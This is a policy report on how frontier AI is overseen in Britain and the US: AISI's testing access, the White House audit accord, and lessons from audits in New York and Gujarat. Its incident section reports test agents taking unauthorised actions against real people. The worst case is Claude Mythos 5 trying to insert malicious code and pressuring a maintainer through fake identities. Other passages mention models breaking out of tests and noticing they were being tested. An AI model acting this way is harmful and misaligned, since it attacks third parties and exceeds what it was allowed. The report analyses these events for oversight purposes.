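AISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This access can go well beyond what customers get. For example, developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and its staff have tested the systems some companies use to monitor their own AI. AISI needs no permission to test models whose weights anyone can download.

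For other models, its access has been uneven.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | MPs reported that some developers had not let AISI test models before release |
| Late 2024 | AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| Spring 2025 | Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it |
| November 2025 | AISI published tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 |
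| July 2026 | A committee chair said the US had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models |
| October 2026 | AISI was testing the latest models, following work with developers and the US government |

Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the MPs in 2024 wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, told Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks", and Narayan did not dispute this. So a company's consent may not be enough if Washington objects.

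No statute settles what AISI must publish or what a company may keep confidential, so both depend on ministers and on AISI's agreements with companies. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The public could read the letter the next day because Burnham had asked AISI to publish it.

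### Britain's missing law

In January 2025, the British government said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Britain still has no such law. In October 2026, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Two days earlier, Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

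The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to a plan. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as hospitals, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider using the bill and the wider regime to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Without such a change, a hospital might have to report an attack by an escaped agent while the agent's developer would not have to.

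The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These include the lack of a legal power to access models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a release. The committee also noted that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

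Burnham's main proposal is for the G20 countries to agree a compact in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, he has "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### What the Astra evaluation added

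AISI's tests of OpenAI's Astra models show what a skilled outsider can contribute. OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating depends partly on whether a model can attack "hardened targets". OpenAI says a model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Outside evidence was mixed at first. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This left room for doubt about a rating that depends on success against such targets.

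AISI's evaluation, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, followed on 1 December. Both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until April. AISI concluded the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

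The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards, so the result is little evidence of what a customer could do with either model. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra itself refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone judging whether the release was safe would need to check that figure and the company's other safeguards, as well as the model's ability.

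Even so, AISI gave some substance to a phrase that had been open to argument. It built a hardened target and reported what happened.

If OpenAI had insisted the models were one level lower, AISI could have argued with the company in private, briefed ministers and, as far as its agreements allowed, published its results. It could not have demanded OpenAI's internal analysis, ordered more tests, imposed a fine or stopped a release. The parliamentary committee noted this weakness, writing that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". In any case, AISI published the December result more than eleven weeks after Astra went on sale.

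California's Attorney General could have used the result as evidence that OpenAI was not following its own framework, and the AI Office could have decided to conduct its own examination of the model. But neither has to respond to a British test.

### When the testers caused the incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

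In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability, so the agents had not escaped. Some of the instructions were also faulty and made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring for the test. Staff stopped the test within an hour. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

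In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that existing security practices advised by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, combined with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is awkward for AISI, which works alongside the centre and publishes its own advice on containing agents.

AISI informed the affected parties and published its account within six weeks. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It has also begun auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

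In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that when staff replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

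This was a candid response, but AISI investigated itself and was negotiating the scope of an outside review with METR, much as OpenAI had done. No regulator was responsible for deciding whether its new precautions were good enough. AISI answers to ministers, who also have an interest in its reputation, and to Parliament, which has had trouble arranging a meeting with it. In a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI took until September to confirm a July request to meet, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The request concerned an inquiry into AI and work, not the incident. AISI gave evidence to the committee on 13 October.

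A government tester that handles dangerous models needs at least the scrutiny it recommends for companies. An outside body could inspect its test environments before it runs risky experiments, and the National Cyber Security Centre already has much of the necessary knowledge. But the centre is also part of the government, so Parliament would still need a way to check the inspection's results.

### The American counterpart

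The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, an agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements in August 2024 giving it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models.

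CAISI, like AISI, depends on companies' consent, but its findings can still matter. Its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex weakened OpenAI's defence in the SB 53 dispute, although the public learned of the result from OpenAI's own safety report.

CAISI's mandate ties it more openly to government policy. The Commerce Department also instructed it to represent American interests against what the department regards as burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, the finding might strengthen the case for European action that its own department opposes. That doesn't mean its tests are biased. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. A result that suits both governments is easier to trust when two institutes have produced it, though allied governments are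 not fully independent of each other.

### Does dependence on consent weaken criticism?

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has argued that AISI should become independent of its parent department but not become a regulator. A reasonable argument for keeping testing separate from regulation is that a company may show an unfinished model, or admit a mistake, to scientists who cannot punish it, and they can then learn about a danger early enough to help fix it.

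AISI's recent record supports this view to some extent. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI evidently kept its access after that criticism, since it later published the December tests of Astra and its successor. AISI also named Anthropic's model as the main offender in AISI's own July incident, and later tested newer Claude models in the same scenario.

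But those findings concerned how models behave, which companies often discuss themselves. The testers were not accusing a company of breaking a promise or telling it to withhold a profitable product. A company would have more reason to withdraw access if they did, and testers who feared losing access might soften their wording without outsiders noticing. METR has acknowledged this pressure in its own work.

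AISI depends less on goodwill than METR does, because the Treasury funds it. However, the government also wants investment and cooperation from AI companies. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role that included work on economic growth (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). She could take AISI's findings directly to the prime minister, but her dual role also made AISI less independent of the policies its findings might reflect badly on.

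Government also has ties to the AI companies. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) objected that Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The committee's chair called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA does not control AISI, but the case shows that a small group of people moves between the top jobs in government and industry.

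ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into a regulator that licenses frontier developers. AISI could then act on its findings, but the same staff would have to explore a model's dangers with its developer and punish that developer. Parliament could instead give AISI a legal right to test models offered in Britain and leave enforcement to another body, as it does with public audit offices. Companies might then volunteer less than they do now, but they could no longer refuse access altogether, and AISI would have less reason to worry about offending them with its reports.

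Such a right would work best for models already on sale in Britain, and less well for an American prototype that has never left its developer's servers, especially if the US government wanted to delay British access.

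## The White House accord of 2026: auditors hired by the companies

No US federal law requires AI developers to let officials test their models. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI requires no licences or safety tests and gives the government no power to stop a launch, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. On 29 September, six companies instead promised the president that they would hire outside auditors. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines for keeping that promise had arrived.

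### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the administration's term for AI. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. (The White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place.) According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the text, each company must set up four "layers of controls and audits":

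1. Internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that ensures "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
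3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The clause about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had broken out of tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

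The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that called it "nonbinding". The accord says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 pledges, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. If the reports are correct, the head of a company the accord covers wrote its terms on auditing.

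### The schedule agreed in December

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

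The last commitment is less firm than the others. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is the only compliance review with a deadline, and each company's own directors will carry it out.

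The deadlines also come in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards. The company and auditor may therefore sign a contract without knowing what the auditor will check. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee may meet before the auditor has reported anything. A company could also publish its roadmap on time but schedule the controls for much later.

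### What the audit promise leaves open

The accord and the December schedule settle some of the questions that determine whether an audit is useful, but leave most of them for the companies to decide.

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may serve? | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Qualifications, and what counts as independent |
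| Against what standard? | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | How strong the controls must be |
| With what access? | Nothing specific | Models, records, staff and internal systems |
| Who pays? | The company hires the auditor | The fee, and whether the auditor may sell the company other services |
| Who gets the report? | A committee of the company's board | Whether the government gets a copy |
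| Will the public see it? | Nothing specific | Everything |
| When must the audit finish? | Only the hiring has a date | The end date, and how often to repeat the audit |
| What if the auditor objects? | The board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | Any deadline, or any duty to pause in the meantime |

The accord's weakest term is its audit standard. Auditors check whether a company's controls operate as intended, without questioning what the company intended. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite a security alarm. The alarm had worked, so an auditor might well have passed it. The failure was the decision to continue, which an auditor would examine only if OpenAI's controls included a rule about when staff must stop a test.

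The minimum standards due in January could fix this, but nobody has said whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. A shared set would let outsiders compare the companies. If each company writes its own, the audits will have the same weakness as SB 53, under which a company that promises less has less to comply with.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence or address conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging. Another might agree to a scope so narrow that a favourable report left out the main risks, and customers could still mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

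Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from the minimum qualifications that Desai recommends. The objections hold regardless, and Desai does not claim that firms like Schellman can do the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's governance and evidence. The accord accepts either, so a company could hire a model-testing group that has never checked whether managers act on warnings, or an accounting firm that cannot tell whether a monitoring system would catch a deceptive agent.

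Desai pointed to one attempt to combine the two, a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of financial auditing but may still be too infrequent for frontier developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that they already meet the third commitment, Anthropic through the METR team it has given office space and OpenAI through its pilots with outside assessors. METR takes no fee, which would make it more independent than an auditor paid by the company it audits. If they are right, the accord would change more at companies with weaker records, such as Meta and xAI.

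The companies have promised that the four layers will give their customers and the public confidence, but the public will probably get little from reports that only directors read. The administration has not set a good example either. In early August, it reportedly finalised a separate voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

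A confidential report can still get a fault fixed if directors act on it. An auditor who finds a serious fault can take it to the board committee, which is supposed to see that the company fixes it. But the committee could accept a promise to fix it after the next release. Independence is also harder to achieve on some boards. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so decides who sits on the board.

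### The task force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and former venture capitalist Scott Kupor. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

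The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

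Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

The task force had already begun to ask for such warnings. After one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications, it told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The request covers much more than SB 53's reporting rule, which almost certainly would not apply to the visa applications because they injured nobody. But the task force has announced no penalty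 for ignoring its request, while a California developer that fails to file a required report faces a fine.

It is unclear whether the task force has its own technical staff. It could borrow some from the intelligence agencies Clayton oversees, including the National Security Agency, or from CAISI, which already tests models for the Commerce Department. But overseeing those agencies or testing models does not give an official the right to read a private auditor's report, and the accord does not require companies to hand one over.

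The task force's members have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for example, has already demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord may make a deception case easier than the 2023 pledges did, because the companies said in writing that the audits were meant to give customers confidence, and anyone can check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be taking a real legal risk, but one that hired a lenient auditor probably would not, because the accord does not define independence.

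The administration also has harsher tools. In June, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Companies therefore have good reason to keep the White House happy. But officials don't have to base their use of this power on whether a developer has kept its promises, so fear of the administration may make companies cooperative without giving them a clear reason to pay for a rigorous audit.

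### The case for moving quickly

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that day he would not "stifle" the technology. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The serious argument behind these slogans is that the accord would bring audits sooner. If the companies keep to the schedule, all six will have outside auditors three months after signing, while the audits cut from SB 53 would have started only in 2030.

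An agreement can also cover conduct that statutes leave out. The accord's first commitment applies during training as well as deployment, so it covers the kind of internal test that may fall outside the EU AI Act. It also covers hacking even when nobody is hurt. Meta signed the accord, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The companies can revise their standards at their regular meetings as models improve, without waiting for a legislature.

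The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that two signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord only "a start".

### The critics' answer

According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* argued that morality is a poor tool for regulating such a dangerous technology and perhaps the last thing people associate with corporate boardrooms. Basu described the accord as industry self-regulation in response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

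That response relies heavily on companies listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer is another internal team, whose members will need more influence than the people who gave those warnings. An outside auditor could help by repeating the team's warnings to the board, if the auditor hears of them.

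Speed is a weaker argument for leaving out the basic terms of an audit. In September, the companies could have agreed as quickly as they did to everything else to bar any firm from auditing controls it designed, or to publish each audit's scope. Clayton knows this subject well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces independence rules for companies' financial auditors.

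Legislators can also mandate audits. Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies, a consulting firm. Desai cautions that, under laws and voluntary schemes alike, part of the market will go without audits if they cost too much for smaller developers. The six signatories can afford thorough audits, though.

### What would show that the accord works

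By early January, anyone should be able to see whether the companies have named their auditors and published their roadmaps. Those steps would show only that the companies had kept the promise in form, as most of the Seoul signatories did by publishing safety frameworks. The audit contracts would be more informative, especially the terms on who pays, which models and records the auditor may examine, and who can edit the report.

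The January standards will be useful if an outsider can apply them. For example, an auditor could say plainly whether a company had followed a rule that staff must halt a test within an hour of an agent reaching the internet, but not whether it had kept a promise of "robust monitoring."

The best evidence would be a published audit that found a serious fault, followed by a dated account of the company's response, especially if the company delayed a release. Auditors could also list the access requests a company refused, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. The task force could publish the number of incidents each company reported, so that journalists and researchers could compare it with the number they uncover themselves. If all six audits found nothing wrong, that would be more worrying than reassuring, given how often OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of its agents.

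## Two tests of mandatory audits: New York employers and Indian factories

There is no evidence yet on how well the White House accord's audits work, but there is some for two older audit schemes. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent audit of their automated hiring tools. The Indian state of Gujarat requires yearly audits of heavily polluting factories. In 2009 and 2010, four economists ran an experiment there to test whether auditors would report more truthfully if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

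### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

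Unlike the White House accord, the city's rules define what makes an auditor independent. They disqualify anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor or has a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool favours people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is

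impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In one of the city's examples, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

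Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish this ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might lose a discrimination case under other laws.

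The ratio can also be unstable when a group is small. The "culture fit" example includes only 12 Asian women, and one more high score among them would raise their ratio to 0.44. For this reason, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The required calculations don't cover age or disability. They also don't show whether a tool picks people who can do the job, since a tool that chose at random would get ratios close to 1.

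The rules define the formula precisely, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a manager's. The law therefore does not apply to an employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight.

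Two companies can use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how their managers weigh the score. Outsiders can't see how managers weigh it. Each employer decides for itself which duties apply, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how much of the required information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

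These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice emailed to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer owed one. Because of these cases, researchers cannot count the employers that don't comply.

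Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had complied by no longer using automated tools for New York jobs, so the law can change what an employer does without producing an audit.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told the same research group in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

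Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, but a discrimination case could cost much more. A rejected applicant can use a published low ratio as evidence in such a case, and federal regulators can use it to decide whom to investigate. The audits that employers chose to publish are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

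Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated hiring tools but does not require bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, though they can still keep bad results to themselves.

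### How the city enforced the law

New York City assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly waited for complaints. This was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants can't complain about software they don't know was used. They are supposed to learn about it from the employer's notice, so an employer that sends no notice also makes a complaint less likely.

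In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this. She said the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem when it looked at the audits posted by 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline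 to complain about hiring tools; 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so both reviews covered companies that had at least tried to comply. An employer that had posted nothing had little to fear from such a review.

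The department could have made more use of the help and legal powers it had. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to give it technical help, but the department seldom asked, and it did not follow its own written procedure for investigations. The Comptroller found that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, although Wright and colleagues had understood the law to require a complaint first.

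The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because the department had barely looked and most of the test complaints had been misrouted. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and use the technology office's expertise. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate fully the 17 possible violations the Comptroller had found, so nobody has established how many were real.

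Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, including a research and analytics division. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In an autumn speech, he emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Levine can issue subpoenas, which could show how an employer's managers use a tool's scores, but the department would first need a reason to suspect that employer.

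### Gujarat's auditors before the reform

New York's main problem was that few audits reached the public. Gujarat had plenty of audits, but many of them were false.

The state's High Court created the system in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing to control pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. A plant that failed to file a report could lose its water and electricity.

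The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the economists estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

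Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the economists that the audit reports were unreliable. The regulator barely read them because it assumed they were inaccurate. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them.

### The four-part reform

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists, working with the regulator, randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one.

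| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The economists assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

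Because auditors were assigned at random, a plant could not replace one who gave it a bad report. The central fee covered the cost of real measurements and did not depend on the result. The colleges usually re-checked readings within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that their readings might be re-checked, but not which ones.

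Late in the second year, the colleges also made secret re-checks at plants under the old system, so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

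At plants under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to file such a false reading, which cut the rate to roughly 5 percent. Firms that audited plants under both systems in the same year reported violations more often at the reformed plants, so the reform did not achieve this by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

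The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases when the plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in less than 10 percent of cases when the plant was less than 50 percent over. The worst polluters had reason to fear an honest report and cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit had much less to fear.

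The reform also didn't lead more plants to file reports. About 30 percent of the plants in each group filed none in the first year, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either year. Some of these plants had closed or were disputing whether they had to file, but others chose to risk a penalty. Better incentives for auditors don't help when a company avoids the audit.

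### Which part of the reform worked?

The economists introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants would still decide whom to hire next year. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

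Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses started, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. The evidence is weaker than the main result because the economists did not randomly assign bonuses among the reformed plants' auditors, and something else could have changed at the same time.

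The experiment also lasted only two years. With more time, auditors might have found ways to collude with the colleges that checked them.

### What carries over to AI developers

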